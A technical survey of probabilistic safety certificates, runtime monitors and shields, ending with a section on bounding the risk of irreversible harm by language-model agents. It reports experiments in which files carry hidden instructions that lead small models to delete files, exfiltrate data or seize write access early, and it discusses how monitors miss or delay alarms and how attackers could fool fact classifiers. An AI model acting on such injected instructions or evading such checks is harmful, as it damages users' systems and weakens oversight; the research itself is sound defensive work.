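The sampling theorem requires constraints that are convex in the unknown parameters. Wu and colleagues ensure this by making W a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as the terms of a polynomial. A neural network with all its weights free doesn't have this form.

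They also assume that the distribution has full support on D, meaning that every neighbourhood of every disturbance in D has positive probability. Under this assumption, they prove that a robust invariant set exists exactly when at least one starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever, so searching for such a set doesn't miss any system that could stay safe. Full support matters because if one disturbance in D can push the system out of a closed set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances can too, and together they have positive probability.

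The guarantee only requires that D contain every possible disturbance. The data can't confirm this, since they may not include a rare, larger disturbance. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded D meets the requirement.

### Drift and events missing from the data

A family of kernels estimated from data covers estimation error but not changes in the system after the data are collected. Badings and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a fixed noise distribution may be a questionable assumption in practice.

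With 10,000 observed steps, the family for the walk contains every p up to 0.412. The robust bound of 5.6 percent holds even if p varies from step to step below that limit. But if wear later raises p to 0.45, the failure probability is 12.8 percent and the bound no longer holds. More data from before the wear doesn't help, because it narrows the family around the old value. A family estimated from only 100 steps would have included 0.45. To cover drift, the analyst has to widen the family using knowledge of how the system can change. Raising the limit on p by 0.05, to 0.462, raises the bound to 16 percent.

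The analyst also decides how the family treats next states that never occurred in the data. An L1 ball of radius 0.1 allows such a state a probability of up to 5 percent if it is on the analyst's list of states, and zero otherwise. For a state-action pair with no visits, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* sets the radius to 2, so the ball contains every distribution on the listed states.

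Badings and colleagues instead assign a probability of zero to every cell that receives no samples, although their formula would give such a cell an upper limit of about 0.85 percent in the satellite test. A cell with a true probability of 1/N receives no samples in about 37 percent of data sets, so the stated confidence of 95 percent doesn't strictly cover these transitions. Using the formula's upper limit would fix this but weaken the guarantee, because many empty cells could each have a probability of up to 0.85 percent.

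### Testing the controller directly

An analyst can also skip the kernel and count failures in complete test runs. If the failure probability is p, then n independent runs all avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, 300 runs without a failure therefore bound the failure probability by 1 percent, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs.

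This method doesn't require a grid, a certificate or the Markov property, and it works with any number of state variables. But the bound applies only to the controller, environment and starting conditions in the test. As Wu and colleagues note, it also applies only up to the length of the test runs. If every run stops after 1,000 steps, the bound doesn't cover later failures.

For the original walk, the two approaches give similar bounds from the same data. A run from state 3 lasts 12.9 steps on average, so 10,000 steps make up about 775 runs, of which about 32 fail. The exact binomial interval for the failure rate has an upper limit of about 5.5 percent. The same type of interval for p gives a failure bound of about 5.1 percent.

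Estimating the kernel has a larger advantage over direct testing when failures are rare. If the unsafe state is 20 instead of 10, the true failure probability from state 3 is 0.07 percent. In 10,000 steps, or about 670 runs, there will probably be no failure, and the direct bound is then 0.45 percent. The Hoeffding limit of p ≤ 0.412 gives a tighter bound of 0.16 percent, because the calculation combines many common steps into a rare sequence that the runs never produced. Unlike direct testing, this assumes that p is the same at states 11 to 19, which the runs seldom visited.

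Direct testing becomes unreliable if engineers test many versions of a learned controller and keep one that passes. A controller that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 runs without failure. Among 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. To keep the overall confidence at 95 percent, each test would need δ = 0.05/20, or about 600 runs instead of 300. A confidence set for the transition kernel of the MDP doesn't need this correction because, if the set contains the true kernel, the robust bounds hold for all 20 controllers at once, including any designed using the same data.

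## What survives of a certificate when the controller or the environment changes?

A reach-avoid supermartingale V must be nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least L = 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. These conditions don't depend on the closed-loop kernel, so they still hold after any change in the controller or the physics. The only other condition, that V falls by at least ε in expectation over one step, does depend on the kernel. It still holds at every state where the distribution of the next state is unchanged, even if that next state lies in a region where the controller or the physics has changed.

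A new obstacle may leave the kernel unchanged, but it enlarges the unsafe set, and V may be too low on the added states.

### Changes in a known region

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) derives a new bound from the old certificate without new training. It assumes that the analyst knows a set of states outside which the dynamics are unchanged, but it assumes nothing about the new dynamics inside that set. The controller, the noise distribution and the initial, terminal and unsafe sets stay the same.

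Let m be the lowest value of V in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the old certificate proves a reach-avoid probability of at least

p′ = min(p, 1 − 1/m).

If m is below 1, it proves nothing.

For the proof, let L′ be the smaller of L and m, so that V is at least L′ at every unsafe state and every changed state. Until V first reaches L′, the process visits only states with the old kernel, where V falls in expectation. By the same argument as before, the process reaches T before V reaches L′ with probability at least 1 − 1/L′, which equals p′. In effect, the proof treats the changed region as unsafe, so the bound holds whether a robot slips there, stops, or behaves differently on each visit.

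Lutz and colleagues also prove that V can't support a higher bound that covers every possible change. If the new dynamics hold the process in place, V doesn't fall, so the decrease condition can hold only if V is at least 1/(1 − p′) throughout the region.

In the walk from 3, the certificate V(x) = (1.5^x − 1 + 0.1x)/2.675 proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 95.4 percent. V is at least 9.5 at states 8 and 9, so if the kernel changes only there, the bound falls to 89.5 percent. The true worst case, in which every visit to state 8 leads to failure, is 90.4 percent. If the kernel changes at state 5, the bound falls to 62.3 percent. A change at state 2 leaves no bound, because every successful run from 3 must pass through 2.

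### Reusing a certificate and training a new one

Lutz and colleagues tested the formula on the nine-room task. They took certificates for nine moves between rooms, trained with the logarithmic method of Badings and colleagues, and let the dynamics change in one of seven rooms, which gave 63 combinations, each with five random seeds. For comparison, they ran the full verification method with the changed room as part of the unsafe set.

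| Method | Average time | Average certified probability |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula to the old certificate | 0.33 s | 0.59 |
| Verify the resulting bound with the full method | 9.2 s | 0.59 |
| Search for a better bound, starting from the old certificate | 192 s | 0.62 |
| Train a new certificate from scratch | 919 s | 0.51 |

The formula was about 2,800 times faster than training from scratch and gave a higher bound on average. A perfect search would never do worse than the old certificate, so the lower average in the last row is due to the difficulty of training. The bounds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for those from the formula.

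The bound can fall even if the controller never goes near the change. One certificate guaranteed a probability of 0.88 for a move from room 4 to room 5. After a change in room 2, which isn't on the way, the guarantee fell to 0.70 because V was low in part of room 2. A crude V in rarely visited regions has little effect on the bound while the kernel stays fixed, but it weakens the bound much more when those regions change. Only two of the nine moves had certificates with V high enough in all the other rooms.

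If a task has several stages, the analyst can also choose a different route. In one example, a change in room 2 reduced the guarantee for a route through that room to zero. A shortest-path search over the updated bounds found another route with a guarantee of about 0.34, using existing controllers and certificates. Over all seven rooms, rerouting with the formula gave an average guarantee of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for a search starting from the old certificates and 0.20 for new certificates. Rerouting did worst when the change was next to the target room, where it averaged 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the search starting from the old certificates.

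### Local repair

If the remaining bound is too low, the analyst can repair the certificate near the change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems without random noise when a new obstacle appears at a known place. The method keeps the old controller and certificate outside a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, it first uses a linear programme to try to adjust the certificate alone. If that fails, it adjusts the controller and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box.

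Combining two valid certificates doesn't always produce a valid one, because the certificate value could rise each time the system crosses the boundary. The method therefore also checks the values of both certificates just before and after each possible crossing.

On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 percent less reward than the originals. These proofs rule out a collision, but they don't cover random disturbances.

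### Changes in an unknown place

If the analyst doesn't know where the dynamics changed, the changed region has to include every state outside T. It then contains the initial states, where V is at most 1, so the formula gives no useful bound. To get one, the analyst needs some limit on the change other than its location.

Updating a neural network controller usually changes its action slightly at almost every state. If no action changes by more than d, the expected next value of V rises by at most L_V L_f d, where L_V and L_f are the Lipschitz constants from the learned certificates. For L_V = 10 and L_f = 1.5, an update with d = 0.003 raises it by at most 0.045. If the expected decrease in V was at least 0.05 everywhere before the update, it is still at least 0.005, so the original bound still holds. By the common-certificate theorem, the bound holds even if the update happens in the middle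 of a run.

Repeated updates can use up this margin. *Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem for a certificate of performance, not safety. It describes a joint test that admits updates only if the certificate's inequality keeps a fixed margin. Joint testing matters because small changes that each fit within the margin can together exceed it.

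### Testing the decrease condition during operation

An analyst who doesn't know whether the kernel has changed can look for evidence in the states the system visits. This is easy without noise, because a single step in which V fails to fall as required is a violation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) monitors a controller and its certificate together in systems without noise, then repairs them. With noise, V may rise by chance on any one step, so the analyst needs to accumulate evidence over multiple steps.

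*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it subtracts the allowed expected change in V from the observed change, then divides by a bound on how far this difference could have fallen below zero. This gives a score W that is never below −1, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.

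While the decrease condition holds, the expected score is at most zero, so the wealth cannot grow in expectation, whatever the stakes. The wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm at that level, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. The guarantee covers a run of any length and requires no model of the new environment beyond the bound used in the score.

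For the walk with V = 1.5^x, an upward step scores 1.5 and a downward step scores −1. If the probability of stepping up is 0.4, the expected score is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 0. If that probability rises to 0.45, the expected score is 0.125, and a suitable stake makes the wealth grow over time.

The choice of stake affects only how quickly the monitor detects a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues predict the next score from past ones. They compare equal weights on all stored scores with weights that favour scores from recent steps or nearby states, and they divide the starting wealth among several such strategies. They also hold some wealth in reserve for new bets, so early losses don't prevent the monitor from detecting a later change.

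### Detection delays

If scores never exceed 1 and their expected value is at least ε at every step, a strategy with the full starting wealth and a constant stake of ε/2 raises an alarm within

(8/ε²) × ln(1/(δγ))

steps with probability at least 1 − γ. For δ = γ = 0.05, this is about 4,800 steps when ε = 0.1 and 19,200 when ε = 0.05. Halving the violation makes this bound four times as long.

In the experiments, Giacobbe and colleagues changed the dynamics of a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a moving point under a linear controller. They ran each setting 50 times, for at most 32,768 steps per run, with δ = 0.05. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm and, in brackets, the number of steps by which half of all runs had raised one.

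| Change | Steps with a violation | Equal weights | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less effective heating | 25% | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% less effective heating | 38% | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, inflow bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Moving point, 5% weaker control | 100% | 19 | 16 |
| Moving point, 20% weaker control | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

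In the building, V rose too much in some states but fell more than required in others, so the average score over a run was negative. A monitor with equal weights therefore has no basis for betting, but one that gives more weight to nearby states can restrict its bets to regions where earlier visits produced positive scores.

The team also monitored 16 neural-network controllers with learned certificates. Across 48 settings with altered dynamics, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43 percent of runs, compared with about 11 percent for the other two. The detection rate is unknown because nobody established which of these runs violated the condition.

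### Missed and late alarms

The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm that the certificate still holds. The parameter δ limits only false alarms, so a monitor that always stakes zero satisfies the guarantee without ever detecting anything. With 5 percent weaker control, every step violated the condition, yet most runs ended without an alarm. The monitor also checks the condition only at states the run has visited, but the proof needs it to hold at unvisited states too.

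An alarm also does not mean that the system has become dangerous. In another experiment, a robot climbs a slope on which it slips backwards more often than the model assumes. In the mildest version, its average progress at the steepest point falls by a quarter. This violates the certificate, but at every point the robot still moves towards its target on average.

An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the environment changes so that every step of the walk from 3 goes up, and the monitor always stakes 1/3. Each step multiplies its wealth by 1.5, so when the walk enters the unsafe state 10, the wealth is 1.5^7, or about 17.1, which is below the alarm level of 20. If the monitor carries its wealth into the next run, the first step raises it to 25.6 and triggers the alarm, after one failure.

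A stake of 1/2 would have raised the alarm at state 9, but it loses more on downward steps. For small δ, no rule for choosing stakes can ensure an alarm before every failure. Under the original kernel, 4.2 percent of runs fail. A monitor with δ = 0.01 may raise an alarm in at most 1 percent of all runs under that kernel, so at least 3.2 percent of runs must fail without one. The same sequences of states can occur after a change, and the monitor will again raise no alarm.

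### Re-certifying, monitoring and planning ahead

| Response | What the analyst must know | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-certify after a change | That a change happened, and either the new kernel or the region it affects | New data and computation each time | No valid bound until the new proof is ready |
| Monitor the certificate | How far V could fall in one step | A small calculation at each step | A late alarm or none |
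| Certify a wider family in advance | Limits on all future changes | A weaker bound even if nothing changes | No protection outside the family |

Suppose the walk's probability of stepping up rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which raises the failure probability from 4.2 to 12.8 percent. To re-certify from data, the analyst can use only steps recorded after the change. With 1,000 such steps and 95 percent confidence, the Hoeffding margin gives a failure bound of about 25 percent. Collecting those steps takes about 58 runs, and seven or eight of them would fail.

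Monitoring detects the change sooner, but not soon enough to prevent failures. Even with the stake that makes wealth grow fastest (1/12 here), an alarm at δ = 0.05 takes roughly 590 steps on average, or about 34 runs, of which four or five would fail.

A certificate for every probability up to 0.45 covers the change from the start, but its bound is 12.8 percent even if the probability stays at 0.40. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, design controllers for this kind of guarantee, letting the noise distribution vary from step to step within a Wasserstein family. They acknowledge that this is conservative if the distribution is fixed but unknown, though requiring the same distribution at every step would make their optimisation intractable. For a controller that keeps learning, the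 certificate can instead cover every controller that uses a given shield, a filter that permits only certain actions in each state.

An analyst can also monitor the certificate for the wider family, which is (11/9)^x − 1 for the walk. A change that keeps the probability at or below 0.45 then triggers an alarm with probability at most δ, so an alarm is evidence that the walk has visited a state where the probability exceeded 0.45.

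## Can the failure probability of a language-model agent be bounded this way?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, and receives the result before picking the next one. Some calls, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. The probability that an agent does irreversible harm before its task ends is a failure probability like those in the earlier sections.

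The main obstacle is that the state must contain the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, because the model bases each call on all of it. The transcript grows at every step, and long transcripts almost never repeat, so an analyst can't see a given one often enough to count what usually follows it.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access and whether it is in a protected directory. Four such facts give at most 16 states, few enough for robust value iteration.

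### Four assumptions

The actions are types of tool call from a fixed catalogue. A type can include an important argument, so deleting a protected file and deleting a temporary one can be different actions. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the run. The construction rests on four assumptions:

1. Given the current facts and action, the rest of the transcript says nothing more about the next facts, and the transition kernel stays the same at every step.
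2. The process never leaves an unsafe state.
3. From every other state, HALT leads with certainty to a safe terminal state.
4. The kernel doesn't depend on which controller chose the action.

The second assumption does not restrict the analysis, because the bound concerns only the first entry into the unsafe set. The third can fail in practice, for example if stopping halfway through a server migration itself does damage. The fourth is plausible for a file system, which responds to a delete command the same way regardless of who sends it. It is less plausible for email. If the catalogue's only email action is "send", two models may write different messages and get different replies, even though both took the same action in the same state.

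None of these assumptions limits how the model chooses calls. It may use the whole transcript, act at random and change its behaviour over time. A shield restricts only which calls the software executes in each state, and it always permits HALT. If the model proposes a forbidden call, the software can halt the run or prompt the model again. Failure means entering an unsafe state within T executed calls.

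### A bound from ordinary logs

The data are recorded runs of an agent. The number of times a call appears in a run can depend on the call's results, which biases simple averages. For example, if a call succeeds half the time and the agent repeats it until it succeeds, the share of successful calls in a run averages 69 percent, because every run ends with a success.

Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing the number of samples for each state and action before anyone examines the logs. The analyst uses exactly that many outcomes, taking the earliest recorded, and discards the rest. If the logs contain fewer, the analyst treats the outcome of that action in that state as completely unknown. For logs that already exist, Baheri and Wei recommend holding out separate data or using a confidence bound that is valid at every sample size.

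An engineer must also list the possible next states for each state and action. The analyst then surrounds each estimated distribution with an L1 ball from the inequality of Weissman and co-authors, restricted to the listed states. If D(s) is the set of actions that the shield permits at s, and C(s, a) is the resulting set of distributions, the recursion is

V_k(s) = max_{a in D(s)} max_{q in C(s,a)} Σ_{s'} q(s') V_{k−1}(s').

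For every k, V_k is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 at the halted state. V_0 is 0 at every other state. V_T(s_0) is an upper bound on the failure probability from s_0, with confidence 1 − δ over the logs.

### Why one bound covers every controller

This recursion uses the maximum risk over permitted actions, so it doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among them. Whatever the transcript contains, the controller picks a permitted action, possibly at random, and the average risk of a random choice can't exceed the risk of the worst permitted action. By induction over the remaining steps, no controller behind the shield can have a failure probability above the bound. An engineer can therefore replace or retrain the model, even during a run, without recalculating the bound, as long as the environment, tools and permissions stay the same.

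For a known kernel, the same maximum gave a bound that was rarely useful, because it included controllers that steer straight into the unsafe set. The shield excludes those controllers. Other shields also give such guarantees. For example, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every controller its shield allows keeps the worst-case probability of a violation below a chosen limit. Baheri and Wei's contribution is to get such a bound from passively recorded logs in which earlier outcomes influenced later choices.

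The same logs can also help choose the shield. If all the confidence sets contain the true distributions, the bound is valid for every shield at once. Baheri and Wei start with a shield that permits everything and forbid one action at a time until the bound meets the risk budget. They prefer to forbid actions that a useful agent rarely needs and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. The search always finds a shield that meets the budget, because a shield that permits only HALT has a failure probability of zero, although it also prevents the agent from doing any work.

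### A grid with a known kernel

The first test used a 7-by-7 grid with a 3-by-3 unsafe block in the middle, a horizon of 16 steps and moves that slip with probability 0.16. The true kernel was known, so Baheri and Wei could calculate the exact worst case. Without a shield, the worst controller almost always reaches the unsafe block.

The method used 12,000 recorded runs to build a shield with a certified risk of 0.072, within the budget of 0.10. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversarial controller that always chose the most dangerous permitted move failed in 1.0 percent of 40,000 runs.

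The eightfold gap comes from the confidence sets. The logs contain 192,000 transitions, and the sample budget for each of 200 state-action pairs is 672, or 70 percent of an even share. At 95 percent confidence, the set for a move with three possible outcomes has an L1 radius of about 0.17, so the recursion may shift almost 9 percent of the probability to the most dangerous outcome at every step. More logs lower the certified risk for the same shield, from 0.189 with 3,000 runs to 0.023 with 120,000.

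Discarding the surplus samples also made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5 percent of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5 percent if the method could have used all the data.

Baheri and Wei tested the confidence level by drawing 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 runs, and building a new shield from each. The exact risk stayed below both the certified risk and the budget in all 200 cases. With 100 successes out of 100 at each size, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 3 percent of datasets produce false certificates, which is consistent with the promised limit of 5 percent.

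### A hazard missing from the logs

The second environment was a simulated file system with four facts, five tools and HALT. The agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production system. It could cause harm by giving itself write access before it had confirmation and then changing production files, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The 4,000 recorded runs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either. Each run had at most ten executed calls, and the risk budget was 0.05.

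Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from these logs. With every one of them, the competent agent completed 99 percent of its tasks.

| Shield | Certified risk | Failure rate with an adversary | Share of state-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated kernel taken as exact (plug-in) | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the recorded agent only | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
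| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust recursion | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in model assigns zero probability to anything absent from the logs, so it certified zero risk even though an adversary caused harm every time. The robust method treats the outcome of a call that never occurred in a given state as completely uncertain, and blocks the call if harm is among its listed possible outcomes.

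The robust method's certified risk of zero comes more from these lists than from the data. With 4,000 samples, a listed outcome that never occurred can still have a worst-case probability of about 3 percent. A total risk that rounds to zero therefore means that the lists allow practically no sequence of permitted calls to lead to harm. If an engineer had left the harmful outcomes off the lists, the robust method could have wrongly certified zero risk, as the plug-in model did.

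### Language models behind the shield

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the shield built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained hidden instructions meant to make the agent do harm. When a controller proposed a forbidden action, the software refused it and prompted the controller again, halting the run after four refusals in a row.

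| Controller | Unsafe runs without shield | Unsafe runs with shield | Tasks completed without shield | Tasks completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

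The seven controllers had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 total runs. Direct testing alone therefore bounds each controller's failure probability at 2 percent and the average across all seven at 0.29 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The largest model caused harm only in runs with hidden instructions (31 of 39 at temperature 0). The shield also helped the 3-billion-parameter model complete tasks. That model tended to try to change permissions before it had confirmation, but when the shield blocked the call, it often went back and got the confirmation. At temperature 0, the smallest model always started with the forbidden call and never completed a task.

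These are small models in a small simulated environment. The theorem covers stronger models too, but only if every action they take goes through the shield and matches an entry in the catalogue.

### How much history can matter

The first assumption is the hardest to justify. Suppose transcripts with the same facts can lead to different next-state distributions after the same action, but these distributions differ by at most η in L1 distance. Baheri and Wei prove that the bound then rises by at most T × η/2, as in the earlier result for small errors in a kernel. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, the bound can rise by 0.05, which is the whole risk budget in the file system.

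They also used the logs to test the assumption, checking whether the next state depends on the previous state once the current state and action are fixed. They found no dependence in any of 160 state-action pairs on the grid or 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation from the state, they found dependence in four of seven pairs, so the test can detect a missing fact.

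But the test can't show that η is as small as 0.01. In the file system, the largest observed difference was 0.08, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20. Even for a call with two possible outcomes, estimating the distribution to within 0.01 takes about 74,000 visits at 95 percent confidence, and the test would need that many for each previous state. It also misses any dependence on older parts of the transcript. Baheri and Wei say that the test can refute a set of facts but can't certify that the set is sufficient.

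The bound rises by at most T × η/2, and can rise by less. A larger η widens the confidence sets but adds no new outcomes to the lists. If no permitted sequence of listed outcomes leads to harm, the bound stays at zero for every η. The file-system guarantee therefore depends less on the Markov assumption than the grid guarantee does, as long as the lists are complete after every possible transcript.

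### Facts, outcomes and the definition of harm

Engineers choose the facts, the lists of outcomes and the unsafe set, and they can't confirm from the logs that they chose well. The bound covers only harm that the unsafe set describes. In the file system, an authorised write counts as safe whatever the agent writes.

Adding an outcome to a list never invalidates the bound, but it can make the bound too loose to be useful. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, point out that agents often write and run their own scripts, and nobody can model those scripts in advance. The list of possible outcomes for a "run script" call would have to include harm. After 4,000 harmless uses, the L1 ball still allows a 3 percent chance of harm per call, so the bound for a run with two such calls would exceed a budget of 5 percent. An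 exact binomial interval would lower the figure to about 0.2 percent per call, which still adds up over a long run.

The software must also be able to tell whether each fact is true. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a cap on total payments, which a program can check exactly, with a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A classifier has to judge whether a message contains personal data, and it is sometimes wrong. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to turn task descriptions and tool outputs into facts. A fixed program then uses those facts to decide which calls to permit, so errors in the facts can lead to wrong decisions.

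Baheri and Wei's theorem doesn't include such errors, but adding a term to the bound covers them. If the software misjudges the facts with probability at most q at each step, whatever the agent does, then the failure probability over T steps rises by at most T × q. Over ten steps, an error rate of 0.5 percent is enough to use up a failure budget of 0.05. An attacker who can write text that fools the classifier may raise q far above the rate measured in ordinary use.

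Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate how such errors combine. In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.272. If they may depend on each other in any way, it can be as high as 0.300. The worst case occurs when the tool fails only on sensitive files and the two sources of a leak never occur together.

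Finding this worst case exactly takes a linear programme that grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the method solves a smaller problem that always gives an upper bound. The tests used recorded agent runs with randomly generated error rates. On one set of terminal tasks, the method blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded 20 percent, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60 percent of them. The method evaluates only the calls so far and the next proposed one. On long runs, the bound can rise to 1 even if each error is unlikely.

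### Predicting one agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) models a single controller instead of covering every possible one. It also describes an agent's situation with yes-or-no facts, but it learns a Markov chain over those facts alone from recorded runs. This chain is an estimate of the closed-loop kernel, so it reflects both the agent's behaviour and the environment's responses. During a run, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no other study in its collection that treats safety as a probability.

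The theorem applies when the facts form a Markov chain. Given enough recorded runs, it guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the calculated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks in the experiments would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The experiments used 30, so the learned models don't have this guarantee. An error of 0.1 would also be too large to certify a failure probability below 10 percent.

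The monitor can still be useful. In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of runs and completed 59.4 percent. The table shows the results when the monitor intervened whenever the predicted probability of safety was below 0.9.

| Response | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |
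| Stop the run | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds of warning. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100 percent.

Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to validity. A list of facts that omits delayed effects can bias the predictions, and their theorem doesn't cover that error. They also mention random variation between runs, especially in states the agent rarely visits.

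Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested the Markov assumption in *SafetyDrift*, using 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. They reduced each step to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The test rejected the Markov property (p < 0.001). Knowing the previous level as well as the current one raised the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75.3 to 81.6 percent.

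The type of task mattered even more. From the "mild" level, the chain for all tasks together gave a 46 percent probability of a violation within five steps. Separate chains gave 85 percent for communication tasks and less than 5 percent for system administration and debugging. A difference of 80 percentage points over five steps requires an η of at least 0.32 under the bound of T × η/2. With an η that large, the bound on the extra risk over ten steps would exceed 1, so it would not limit the probability of a violation.

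This evidence counts more against chains of one agent's behaviour than against Baheri and Wei's assumption. An agent that writes to clients sends more emails than one that fixes code, so the next risk level depends on the task even if every tool responds the same way. Baheri and Wei model what happens after a given action, which removes this source of dependence. Dhodapkar and Pishori still found their chains useful for early warnings. With a separate chain for each type of task, their monitor detected 36 of 38 violations in test runs and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs.

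Their model also has no terminal state for a finished task, so every run in it eventually ends in a violation. They note that real agents finish and stop, so they use probabilities over a few steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead fits a chain that can end in success or failure, and rejects the chain if it fails either of two tests. One test compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the data, and the other checks whether a model with a longer memory fits better. On 15 artificial datasets with a two-step memory, the first test never detected the longer memory and the second always did. A chain can therefore reproduce the time to success and still be wrong about what follows a given state. Tests on traces from real agent benchmarks remain future work.

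A chain learned without a monitor may also stop describing the agent once the monitor intervenes. Ray shows that when blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, records of unblocked runs may not determine how often the agent and monitor together fail. Such a change doesn't affect Baheri and Wei's bound, because their recursion already uses the worst permitted action at every step.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) derives lower bounds on the probability that a chatbot stays safe over several turns of a conversation, but the formal guarantee covers only attackers who make small edits to reference messages.
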